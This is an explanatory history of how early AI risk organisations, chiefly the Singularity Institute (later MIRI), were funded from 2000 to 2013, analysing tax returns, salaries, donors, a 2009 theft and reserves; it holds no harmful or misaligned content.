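# Funding and donors of AI risk work between 2000 and 2013

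## The organisations that needed money and the records they left

Between 2000 and 2013, a handful of small organisations worked on the risk that machines smarter than people could harm or even destroy humanity. This work consisted mostly of writing essays and papers on how to give a powerful AI goals that are safe for humans, trying to forecast when such a machine might arrive, running conferences, and putting a lot of effort into persuading clever people to take up the subject. Private individuals paid for most of the salaries, office space and occasional hall hire.

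Universities, governments and foundations paid for rather little. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, attributes this partly to funders of academic research preferring work that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home. His institute began with none of these. Public money did reach related subjects. The European Union paid Oxford researchers to study the ethics of human enhancement. Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, pointed out that US military money supported research on the ethics of armed robots, but complained that such projects dealt only with limited AI and ignored smarter-than-human AI.

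These explanations come from people who wanted the money. They are probably right but incomplete in the case of foundations, because MIRI, the field's best-documented organisation, hardly asked them for any. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) dates its first grant applications to late 2013, and none had brought in any money by the following spring. Institutional philanthropy, meaning foundations with staff who investigate and make grants, became involved later. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became one of MIRI's largest supporters, made a grant to it in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The lack of foundation money before 2013 should therefore not be taken to mean that foundations had considered the work and rejected it.

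### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a twenty-year-old writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Enthusiasts used "singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval they expected to follow. At first the founders meant to bring it about themselves. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in an April notice that the institute's long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond human level. The institute intended it to be a "Friendly AI", its name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are safe for people.

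That plan needed programmers. The institute began developing a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and abandoned it in 2003. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute described its purpose until 2006 as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, and from 2010 as developing the theory of safe AI and fostering a community of researchers. Its expenses changed with its mission. It ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and housed visiting fellows from 2009. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the staff in February 2011 and published the notes (GiveWell 2011). The staff listed salaries for four full-time employees, plus room, board and in some cases a small monthly stipend for the fellows. These costs paid for people's time and included no significant spending on computers.

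In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, and agreed to change its own name so that the public would stop confusing the two. On 30 January 2013 it announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Some chronologies date the renaming to 2012, probably because they conflate it with the sale. Here, "Singularity Institute" means the organisation before the 2013 announcement, and "MIRI" means the organisation after it.

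The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that lasted until 2024. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, learnt that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. Martin's gift came in 2005. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of it went to Bostrom's group, enough to fund a few people for three years.

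FHI needed money to pay researchers whom no ordinary department would have hired to do this work. In the early years it had three besides Bostrom. At first they worked mainly on human enhancement, global catastrophes of all kinds and how to reason about such uncertain subjects, rather than on AI. Sandberg places the turn to AI as a main research topic around 2010, and FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Counting all of FHI's income from 2005 onwards as AI risk funding therefore overstates the total, by a lot in the first five years.

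Two more organisations started in 2012. One was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which trains people in reasoning and decision-making. It developed inside the Singularity Institute, which announced it that May, and had its own finances by 2013. MIRI admitted that it could not easily separate CFAR's 2012 gifts and expenses from its own, so some of what looks like AI risk funding that year paid for CFAR's training.

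The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studied threats to human survival, including AI. Like FHI, it needed money for academic staff. It adds little to a history that ends in 2013, since MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) still described it as a new organisation.

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, backed the Singularity Institute from its first big fundraising drive, in the winter of 2005–06, and later gave through his Thiel Foundation. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype and later CSER, has given to both FHI and MIRI.

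### Charities, returns and kinds of gift

The Singularity Institute was a tax-exempt charity under US law, known as a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that covers such charities. They generally pay no tax on their income, and donors who itemise their deductions can subtract their gifts from their taxable income. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the institute's status on 8 April 2001 in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, and the institute began taking donations at once, by cheque or PayPal.

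The status he announced was that of a public charity. A charity of this sort usually has to pass the public support test, which requires it to draw enough of its income from a broad public. If it fails, the tax authority will treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Besides giving money, many small donors can therefore help an organisation with a few rich backers keep its public charity status.

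In return for the exemption, a charity files a yearly return called Form 990, which sets out its income, spending, assets and officers' pay. Small charities may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. Anyone may read these returns. The *Form 990* (2001) of the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco charity, has "Open to Public Inspection" printed in its heading. *SIAI* (2011), an essay by a prospective donor, reviews the Singularity Institute's returns for 2002 to 2009 and finds a few arithmetic errors. Its title is the institute's old initials. Half of the returns were on the short form, and the writer had no data for 2000 or 2001.

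A research group inside a British university files nothing like this under its own name, and its income and spending pass through the university's accounts. That is a large part of why most of the surviving record concerns the Singularity Institute. US law made the institute's returns public, and its staff wrote a great deal about themselves online. The institute's books are a good guide to its own finances but not to FHI's.

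The institute did much of its fundraising through matching challenges, in which a backer promises to add a set sum, usually a dollar, for each dollar that other people give before a deadline, up to a cap. In the winter of 2010–11, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $125,000, so reaching the cap would have brought in $250,000. Readers of old campaign pages have to check whether a figure includes the match, because a "target" may count only the public's gifts, while a total reported afterwards may count both, as it does in MIRI's account of its summer 2014 drive.

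Donors also restrict some gifts to a named project, and the charity may not spend that money on anything else. An unrestricted gift can go to rent, salaries or whatever the director thinks most urgent. In 2014, for example, MIRI had earmarked funding for AI Impacts, a project on forecasting the development of AI, and planned to contribute articles to it only until that funding ran out.

A charity's own plans for its money are easily confused with restrictions set by donors. After the sale of the Summit, MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) announced that most of the proceeds would go into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers and would not support daily operations. No donor had required this, so MIRI could in principle have changed the plan, which it could not have done with a grant tied to a project.

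The distinction shaped FHI's research. Sandberg reprints an online comment in which someone at the institute blamed the scattered look of its output on a shortage of unrestricted funds. The commenter explained that without enough private money, the researchers sought academic grants, which obliged them to do work they thought less important. The commenter was also appealing to potential donors, and so had a motive to blame a lack of funds, but Sandberg says much the same in his own voice years later, when he no longer had anything to raise money for.

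### What survives

The evidence falls into a few types, each with a typical weakness. Tax returns are the most reliable, since a charity signs them under penalty of perjury, but they give no reasons. The institute's own web pages contain the most commentary, but staff could alter them afterwards. The surviving copy of the January 2013 newsletter is dated 9 January but uses the name that the institute announced three weeks later, so presumably someone edited it later. Outside assessments begin only in 2010, when GiveWell published *Singularity Summit* (2010) because readers kept asking whether the institute was worth a donation. Its writer had learned about the subject from two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president.

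The donor list and the accountants' reports come from MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, a web page that MIRI still keeps up.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns (Form 990 and 990-EZ) | Income, spending, assets and officers' pay, year by year | Donors' reasons and most of their names; the set used in *SIAI* starts in 2002 |
| Accountants' reports | An outside check on MIRI's accounts, from 2012 | Every earlier year |
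| Donor lists | Names of larger givers | Gifts under $5,000, and anyone who preferred not to appear |
| Campaign pages and newsletters | Targets, deadlines, backers, progress partway through | Often the final sum |
| MIRI's annual reviews | Income broken down by giver and by campaign | Exact figures; staff kept correcting the donor database |
| Donors' own statements | The motives that donors gave in public | Other motives, and the donors who said nothing |
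| University accounts and histories | Founding gifts and project grants | A separate line for AI |
| Outside assessments | Staff's answers on costs and plans | Anything before 2010 |

In its review of 2013, MIRI defined the year as 1 March 2013 to the end of February 2014, and the charts in that review divide earlier years, back to 2010, in the same way. MIRI did this because its winter fundraiser covers December and January, and some of the gifts do not arrive until February. Its tax returns follow the calendar year, so the two sets of figures will not agree, as MIRI warned readers at the time.

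The next review switched to calendar years, so both reviews cover January and February 2014, and adding their totals counts those months twice. During 2014 MIRI also adopted accrual accounting, which records income when the organisation becomes entitled to it, even if the cash comes later.

The date of one gift affects how MIRI's 2013 and 2014 compare. Jed McCaleb, the programmer behind the Ripple payment system, gave MIRI cryptocurrency that it valued at about $525,000. Timelines Wiki dates the gift to roughly January 2014. MIRI's accounts run from March to February and put the gift under 2013, which is consistent with that date. But the 2014 review also puts it under 2013, even though the review is supposed to use calendar years. Either the wiki's date is some weeks out or the review carried over an old figure. MIRI reported 2014 as slightly down on 2013, but if the gift is counted in 2014,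 that becomes much the better year.

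## Tax filings: what the Singularity Institute took in and spent

The charts in MIRI's reviews start in 2010, so yearly totals for the first decade have to come from its tax returns. MIRI links to a return for every year since 2000, including the two missing from Brandon Reinhart's essay *SIAI*. Reinhart had pledged to pay for one person to attend the institute's training camp in rational thinking and wanted to know whether to give more. He copied the figures from the 2002 to 2009 returns into a spreadsheet and checked whether they were consistent from year to year. A charity's opening balance, plus its income, minus its spending, should equal its closing balance, which should also be the next year's opening balance. When the figures didn't match, he searched the rest of the return for the difference.

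He had expected the institute to be losing money and relying on many small gifts. He found he was wrong on both counts and decided to donate, which he told readers at the start. His sums are fairly easy to check, but his general praise of the institute calls for more caution.

The figures from 2010 onward come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of charity returns. For earlier years the database has copies of the forms but no extracted figures. Reinhart put most of his yearly totals into charts and wrote out only a few, so the early rows below have dashes for sums that neither he nor ProPublica states as a number. The 2009 income is the institute's gross receipts, which are everything it took in before costs. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, emailed that number to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, after he interviewed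 the staff in February 2011.

| Year | Form | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2002 | 990-EZ | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2003 | 990-EZ | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2004 | 990-EZ | — | — | Surplus | $32,450 |
| 2005 | 990 | — | — | Surplus | $165,284 or $95,105 |
| 2006 | 990 | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2007 | 990 | At least $323,000 | — | Surplus | — |
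| 2008 | 990-EZ | — | — | Deficit | — |
| 2009 | 990 | $631,794 | — | Surplus before the theft | $169,602 |
| 2010 | 990 | $914,898 | $644,669 | +$270,229 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | 990 | $946,356 | $955,744 | −$9,388 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | 990 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | +$319,847 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | 990 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | +$1,020,290 | $1,778,189 |

Net assets are what the institute owned less what it owed. It owed no more than about $23,000 at the end of each year from 2010 to 2013, so its total assets were nearly the same as its net assets. The figure for the end of 2009 is the 2010 balance minus the 2010 surplus ($439,831 − $270,229), which is correct only if nothing else changed the balance during 2010. The minimum for 2007 is the sum of three large gifts that Reinhart found in the returns.

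The 2005 and 2006 returns give different balances for the end of 2005. Reinhart calculated that the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but its 2006 return opens with $95,105, which is $70,179 less. The 2005 return also lists an estimated $72,000 of programme spending, and he concluded that the institute had failed to deduct most of this from its year-end balance. Later returns add up, so he did not think any money had gone missing. If he is right, the lower balance is correct and the institute's 2005 surplus was about $63,000 rather than $133,000. The error would then be larger than the surplus, which suggests that nobody was checking the books very carefully.

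He also found an error of a few dollars in 2004, which he put at $4.86, though the two balances he quotes differ by $4.65. There are later mismatches too, with the 2012 balance $2,000 higher than the year's surplus can explain and the 2013 balance $5,609 higher. These may not be errors, since charities can record some changes in value directly in their balance without counting them as income.

The institute was tiny for its first few years. Its bank balance at the end of 2004 would have covered about five months of Yudkowsky's later salary. Donations then grew steadily, with a marked jump in 2006, when large donors arrived. Reinhart found only one deficit in the decade, in 2008, which looked to him like the institute spending the previous year's surplus. The institute filed the short form that year, so its finances for 2008 are among the least detailed.

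From 2010 it is possible to see where the money came from and how much of it went on pay.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Gains from selling assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Officers' pay | $201,200 | $293,547 | $239,592 | $221,132 |
| Other wages | $0 | $27,083 | $188,729 | $80,257 |

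The institute's total income barely changed between 2010 and 2011, because income from the Summit made up for a 12 per cent fall in donations. Spending rose by almost half in 2011, and the institute ended the year with slightly less than it had at the start.

In 2012 and 2013, a fifth of income came from selling assets, so total income exceeded donations by more than $300,000 each year. The 2012 gain is consistent with the sale of the Summit that December. ProPublica's summary does not identify what MIRI sold in 2013.

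### Grants, salaries and fellows

At first the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Reinhart lists them for 2002, 2003 and 2004 in one passage and extends the arrangement to 2005 in another. He says the institute noted in its returns that it had used no public funds for these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer.

US law forbids a charity to enrich the people who run it. Grants to a charity's own founder invite the suspicion that it is doing so, and the institute probably added the note to address that suspicion. Reinhart does not report whose money paid for the grants instead, but it presumably came from people close to the institute. The assurance is weaker than it sounds, because if insiders covered Yudkowsky's living costs, the institute could spend the public's gifts on everything else and had the same total to spend as if it had pooled all the money.

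From 2006 the institute reported all pay to its main officers as salary. Their total pay jumped that year, as did donations, then fell steadily up to 2009 while the institute added new programmes. Reinhart credited careful management. He may be right, but staffing changes could also explain at least part of the fall. Timelines Wiki records that Tyler Emerson, the executive director since 2004, left early in 2009, and the total drops whenever a paid officer leaves and the successor starts later or costs less. Some of the new work also went to visiting fellows, who were not officers and cost much less. Officers' pay rose again by 46 per cent between 2010 and 2011.

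Sources give different figures for Yudkowsky's salary. His base pay rose by 20 per cent in 2008, and the 2009 return listed about $95,000. Reinhart had guessed $70,000 before he looked. Yudkowsky replied that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary in the 2009 tax year, and that his real salary had stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. If so, the $95,000 covered thirteen months, which works out to about $88,000 a year. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned around $80,000; they may have been rounding, or he may have taken a pay cut. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer in industry.

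The staff also gave Karnofsky the other salaries. Michael Vassar, the president, earned about $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. With Yudkowsky's pay, the total was $226,000 a year.

The visiting fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month. Only three people, including Jasen Murray, who ran it, received a stipend. Each got $1,500 a month, $4,500 in total, so most of the rest must have gone on housing and food. Twelve months at this rate would cost $180,000, nearly as much as all the officers' pay in 2010, but the programme did not run for all of 2011. Murray told Karnofsky that it would end in March and that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow from June to mid-August. The staff also claimed that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. They gave no figures, and the claim can't be checked against a tax return, because returns don't link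 gifts to the events that prompted them.

Karnofsky published all these sums as rough estimates, which can be checked against the 2010 return. The staff put total spending at about $500,000 a year, whereas the institute reported $644,669. The staff probably left out the Summit, a conference that brought in $158,891. If it cost about that much to run, the institute spent roughly $486,000 on everything else, which is close to the staff's estimate. Salaries and the fellows account for $406,000 of the staff's $500,000, leaving less than $100,000 for offices, travel, accountants and other expenses.

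The institute's representatives estimated its income less accurately than its costs. In a February conversation, they thought it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over "the last year", but it reported $756,002 in donations alone for 2010. Willey did warn Karnofsky afterwards that the 2010 total would be higher than the one for 2009. It's still odd that people who knew the institute's costs so well underestimated its donations by so much, though the two periods may not match exactly, since "the last year" is ambiguous.

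### The Singularity Summit

The Summit was the only activity that earned the institute much money. Reinhart writes that the conference was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. But he also writes that the institute first received programme income in 2007, all of it from the Summit, and he does not explain the discrepancy. The 2007 income might have come from early payments or informal sponsorship, but this is a guess.

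The institute put the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577. That sum does not appear on any single line of the return because the institute spread it over several categories, such as travel, contracts and programme expenses. A return therefore shows how much the institute spent on travel in a given year, but not how much of that travel was for the conference. Reinhart found the same problem with the fellows' programme, some of whose costs are listed under "other" expenses. He asked the institute to itemise its programme costs in more detail than the law required.

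The Summit's costs rose every year, and income from tickets and sponsors kept pace. Reinhart dates the first real surplus to 2010. He did not yet have the 2010 return when he wrote this, so he must have got the information from the institute. The staff had told Karnofsky much the same about two months earlier, describing the Summit as "(slightly) revenue-positive". ProPublica's figures confirm the income but give no separate cost for the conference, so the claim of a surplus depends on the staff's account.

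Whether the Summits made a slight surplus may depend on whether staff salaries are counted as a cost. According to Timelines Wiki, Willey was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012 while she was also the institute's chief operating officer. She earned about $50,000 a year. If she spent a third of her time on the conference, that adds about $17,000 to its cost, perhaps enough to turn a slight profit into a loss. The staff may have included part of her salary in their calculation, but they didn't tell Karnofsky whether they had.

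Reinhart argued that a conference that breaks even gives the institute free publicity and contacts, so any donor it attracts is a net gain. A loss of a few thousand dollars would hardly weaken this argument, so the exact result does not matter much. If the conference had a bigger drawback, it was that it took up the attention of a very small staff, which tax returns do not record.

Programme income reached $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. Most of it probably came from the Summit, but some may have been fees for the rationality training that the institute was also running by then, first as a summer camp and then through CFAR. In 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit and CFAR had become independent, programme income almost disappeared and total spending fell by nearly half.

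### The 2009 theft

In November 2009 the institute discovered that a contractor had been stealing from it. Willey, who had joined that September as an administrative intern, found the theft when she noticed discrepancies in the accounts that everyone else had missed. Timelines Wiki bases this on Willey's own recollection in 2022, more than twelve years later. Neither the wiki nor Reinhart explains how the contractor gained access to the money or over what period the theft took place.

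In its 2009 return, the institute reported losing $118,803 to theft by a contractor, or 19 per cent of everything it received that year. Without the theft, it would have ended the year with about $288,000 instead of $169,602, so the contractor took roughly two-fifths of what would have been its reserves.

By the end of the year the institute had made Willey its chief compliance officer, responsible for financial controls, and in April 2010 she became chief operating officer. Most of what is known about the other changes comes from a comment under *SIAI*. The commenter, who admitted to not knowing all the details, wrote that board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and that they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. Most of the board was new. Three of its five members were recent major donors, and the other two were Vassar and Yudkowsky. Having major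 donors oversee the spending probably gave other donors some reassurance, but it also gave those three more say over the institute than their gifts alone would have.

The institute pressed criminal charges instead of bringing a civil suit because, according to the same commenter, it wanted to deter others from trying. Reinhart reported in 2011 that it was seeking restitution through the courts, and Timelines Wiki records that it eventually recovered "some funds" without giving an amount. For the institute's returns, ProPublica lists no "other revenue" for 2010 through 2012 and only $3,079 for 2013, so the institute either entered the recovered money under another heading or received it later.

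Some of Reinhart's readers thought the theft cast doubt on much more than the institute's bookkeeping. One called it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity, which also claimed to teach people to think better, had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary danger. This reader wanted the institute to publish the police report and the contractor's contract. Another pointed out that code is about as easy to steal as money, and that a group hoping to build a powerful AI would need very good security. Others answered that the institute treated its AI research far more cautiously than its bank account and was not yet building anything.

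The most sensible comment was that one failure of internal controls is, other things being equal, some evidence of more to come. The institute had already misstated its balance by $70,179 about three years before the theft, so a donor in 2009 had two reasons for concern. By 2011 the new controls should have eased those concerns, but MIRI publishes no accountants' report for any year before 2012, so outsiders had to take the institute's word for them.

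### How long the reserves would have lasted

Reinhart found that the Singularity Institute's reserves of $169,602 at the end of 2009 would not have covered another year of spending at the same rate.

His finding holds even without a total for that year's spending. Yudkowsky's reported pay was about $95,000. The 2007 Summit had cost $101,577, and Reinhart writes that the conference became more expensive every year. Together these two items come to more than $196,000, which exceeds the balance. At the institute's 2010 rate of spending, the reserves would have lasted about three months.

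For later years the calculation is straightforward. Dividing the year's spending by twelve gives the monthly rate, and dividing the net assets by that rate gives the runway:

- End of 2010: $644,669 ÷ 12 = $53,722 a month, and $439,831 ÷ $53,722 = 8.2 months.
- End of 2013: $702,093 ÷ 12 = $58,508 a month, and $1,778,189 ÷ $58,508 = 30.4 months.

In between, the runway was 5.4 months at the end of 2011 and 6.9 months at the end of 2012.

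This method may understate the runway, because the Summit brought in its own money and the institute would not have had to pay for it out of reserves. Subtracting programme income from the 2010 spending leaves $485,778, or $40,482 a month, and extends the runway to 10.9 months. The same adjustment gives 7.7 months for 2011 and 8.9 for 2012. Reinhart's finding therefore holds for every year-end from 2009 to 2012 with either method.

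It stopped being true in 2013, because MIRI's reserves more than doubled and its spending fell to a little over half of the 2012 level. The growth in reserves would have been enough by itself, since they would have lasted sixteen months even at the 2012 rate of spending. However, MIRI planned to put most of the Summit proceeds into its fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than spend them on ordinary bills. A runway of 30 months is therefore a reasonable upper limit but a somewhat generous description of MIRI's plans.

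The staff told Karnofsky that they liked to have a slight surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire or an opportunity such as a conference came up, so a short runway isn't necessarily a sign of bad management. That aim is much more modest than a full year's reserve. Reinhart wanted a larger reserve because he thought good programmers and academics would be expensive to recruit, and an institute with money in the bank could act when it found them. He also worried about what would happen if donations fell, with good reason, because most of the income came from a few people. Income from thousands of small donors is fairly predictable, but an organisation with a handful of large donors can lose a big part of its income when one person changes their mind. With five months of reserves, it would then have to cut staff or programmes almost at once.

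### Unpaid work and results

The institute also depended on work that never appears in its accounts as a cost. According to Timelines Wiki, it appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and started a mailing list for volunteers a month later. Michael Anissimov volunteered for two years before the institute made him its advocacy director in 2004, and he went back to volunteering when he left in 2013. Many of the visiting fellows worked for room and board. Even salaried staff contributed by accepting lower pay, if Reinhart is right that Yudkowsky could have earned more elsewhere. The tax returns, especially the early ones, therefore make the institute look smaller than it was. There is no good way to estimate the difference, because nobody seems to have recorded the hours.

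Reinhart judged the institute's use of its money "highly efficient". The tax returns cover only what the institute spent, so to assess what it produced he relied on lists of papers, talks and events, much of which he took from the institute itself. Towards the end of his essay he conceded that donors can learn only so much from tax documents, and he asked how they would be able to verify the value of the institute's core research in the years ahead.

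The early grants paid Yudkowsky to work on AI in the last years of Flare, the institute's abandoned programming language. The staff later told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. The tax returns can't show whether that was an expensive mistake or a wise change of course.

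## Donor lists: who gave and how concentrated the giving was

US charities must report their larger donors to the tax authority, but they may leave the names out of public copies. MIRI's return for 2014, which the website Civic Intelligence republishes, has the word "restricted" in place of each donor's name, address and gift. The names of the Singularity Institute's donors come mostly from lists the institute published, and from one return that included more donor information than usual.

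While writing *SIAI*, Reinhart came across the Singularity Institute's filing for 2009, which gave details of large gifts from several earlier years. Its preparer had probably included some of the calculations for the public support test, which requires a charity to track its largest donors. Reinhart took the 2010 gifts from the institute's website, left out any he knew to be under $5,000, and learned of a 2006 gift from Peter Thiel by asking the staff. His list covers only the institute, and he warned readers that it was incomplete.

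### The main givers

Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the institute's first funding. The amount is unknown. They may also have paid for Yudkowsky's early research grants, but this is only a guess.

Large outside donors arrived in 2006, and Reinhart could determine how much three of them gave in 2007. Thiel, by far the most famous of the three, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

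The best source for later donors is MIRI's *Top Contributors* web page, which names people and organisations that have given $5,000 or more in total. The lifetime totals below come from the version of 30 April 2026. The dated gifts come from Reinhart, Karnofsky's interview with the staff and MIRI's review of 2013.

| Donor | Known for | Dated gifts up to February 2014 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
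| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Co-founders of the institute | First funding, sum unknown | Not listed |
| Robert Zahra | — | $123,000 (2007) | Not listed |
| Brian Cartmell | — | $75,000 (2007) | $146,700 |
| Peter Thiel | Co-founder of PayPal | $125,000 (2007), $250,000 (about 2010), $250,000 (2013–14) | $1,627,000, as the Thiel Foundation |
| Edwin Evans | Co-founder of Linc Global, a company | — | $639,196 |
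| Rick Schwall | Founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, which he also finances | — | $573,730 |
| Loren Merritt | Developer of x264, software for compressing video | — | $750,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype developer | $100,000 (2013–14) | $1,631,447 |
| Jed McCaleb | Developer of Ripple | $525,000 in XRP (2013–14) | $773,137 |

Several of these people had earned their money or reputations in software. Evans was also chairman of MIRI's board by 2014. Reinhart is on MIRI's list with $50,050, much more than he originally pledged.

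### Problems with the lifetime totals

The right-hand column doesn't work as a ranking of who kept the institute going before 2014, for several reasons.

MIRI names only donors who want recognition, fewer than 200 of the 4,872 contributors it counts over its whole history. Zahra's 2007 gift alone would put him high on the list of past contributors, just behind someone who gave $123,842, but neither he nor the Atkinses appear. They may have preferred not to be named, or MIRI's early records may be incomplete, since staff were still filling gaps in the donor database in 2014.

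Most of the totals also include money given after 2013, in some cases long after. McCaleb's XRP gift is about two-thirds of his total. Tallinn's $100,000 is only 6 per cent of his, although he also gave before 2013. An older version of MIRI's transparency page, from about 2024, allows a rough check on when Tallinn gave. It lists donors who had given at least $500,000, apparently in order of size, with Tallinn below the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on such risks. That charity's total is now $1,101,000. If the order reflects size, Tallinn had given no more than that by then, and at least $530,000 of his total has come since. Schwall is on the current page but was not on the older one. He has probably passed $500,000 since then, though he may have given that much earlier and only later agreed to be named.

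MIRI, however, lists Thiel's foundation among donors who have given little or nothing in the past five years. His three dated gifts come to $625,000, so about $1 million of the foundation's total must have come in other years, or more if he made some of the dated gifts personally.

Finally, MIRI credits donors with the matching funds their gifts attracted. This is reasonable when an employer matches an employee's gift, but it can count money twice when the match came from another donor on the list. If Tallinn matched somebody's $5,000, MIRI might credit that person with $10,000 and Tallinn with $5,000, although it received only $10,000 altogether. MIRI does not explain how it handles such cases, so the donors' totals may add up to more than it received.

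### Concentration at three dates

Donor concentration is the share of income that comes from the few largest givers. Calculating it requires figures for gifts and income from the same period. The calculation is more or less possible for three dates.

| Period | Largest known gifts | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell: $323,000 | Probably no more than $631,794 | At least 51% |
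| About 2010, staff estimate | Thiel: $250,000 | $500,000–700,000 | 36–50% |
| 2010, donations on the tax return | Thiel: $250,000 | $756,002 | 33% |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn: $875,000 | $1,570,000 | 56% |

Reinhart gives the institute's 2007 income only in a chart, so the share that came from the three gifts can't be calculated exactly. He found that donations had grown steadily, so the institute probably received less in 2007 than the $631,794 it received in 2009. The three gifts totalled $323,000, which is 51 per cent of the 2009 figure, so their share of the 2007 income was probably higher than that. If the 2007 income was $450,000, the share was 72 per cent. Reinhart says the three gifts made up most of that year's donations, which is consistent with either percentage.

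When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they estimated that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year. They had underestimated their income, so his share was smaller than these figures imply. If his gift fell in calendar 2010, it made up a third of that year's donations and 27 per cent of all income, including the Summit's receipts.

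The closest 2010 equivalent to the three-donor share for 2007 combines Thiel's gift with the $125,000 that Evans and Tallinn together offered as matching money in the winter of 2010–11. The total is $375,000, or 50 per cent of the donations ProPublica gives for 2010. The true share could be several points higher or lower, because some of the match may have arrived in 2011 and Evans or Tallinn may have given more outside the drive.

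The last period has the best data, because MIRI published a breakdown:

- McCaleb gave $525,000 in XRP.
- Thiel gave $250,000.
- Tallinn gave $100,000.
- All other individuals, together with employers who matched their gifts, gave $690,000.
- Investling gave $89,000 in kind, meaning goods or services instead of money.
- "Give for Free" schemes, mainly a credit card that passes a little of its revenue to MIRI, brought in $5,000.

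The $875,000 is 56 per cent of the $1,570,000 total without the in-kind gift, or 53 per cent with it. MIRI left out its Google Grants, which are free advertising. McCaleb alone gave a third of the total, the same share as Thiel in 2010.

### The gift in XRP

The 56 per cent figure depends on what McCaleb's gift was worth. He gave XRP, the currency used on the Ripple payment system, and MIRI valued it at its market price when it arrived. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, called this the straightforward valuation and admitted that a more accurate one would be hard to justify on principle, because the price of XRP moved so much. The market price also applies to the amounts people normally trade, and a charity that sells a very large holding at once may push the price down. MIRI could not pay salaries in XRP, so the gift's value to it depended on how many dollars it got for the currency.

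The price of XRP rose sharply soon after the gift. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, which was 73 per cent more than the $131,250 at which it had valued that quarter. At that rate the whole gift would have been worth about $908,000. The three largest donors' share of the year's income could plausibly range from 47 per cent, if MIRI had sold all its XRP for half the original valuation, to 64 per cent, if it had sold all of it at the March rate.

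Muehlhauser thought it quite plausible that MIRI would eventually get $525,000 or more. This was a sensible expectation, since MIRI needed only another $298,000 from the remaining three-quarters. But the 2014 return, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, shows that MIRI sold securities for $871,600, which was $129,329 less than their cost or recorded value. The return does not separate XRP from other holdings. Prices were good at the start of the year, so some of the later sales must have gone badly, possibly including sales of XRP.

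The same return helps settle whether McCaleb made the gift in 2013 or around January 2014, the date Timelines Wiki gives. Charities report non-cash gifts separately, and for 2014 MIRI reported only one, of securities worth $104,822. Its miscellaneous investments fell from $512,105 to $13,996 over that year. These figures would fit MIRI having received the XRP before the end of 2013 and sold nearly all of it during 2014. The wiki's date is therefore probably a little late, and 2013 was the better year for donations, as MIRI claimed.

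### The public support test

Heavy dependence on a few donors can also threaten an organisation's legal status as a public charity. Each year a public charity attaches Schedule A to its Form 990 and ticks a box to show why it qualifies. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, an organisation that can't tick any of the boxes should file Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. Donors to private foundations face tighter limits on what they can deduct from their taxable income, so an organisation has good reason to stay a public charity.

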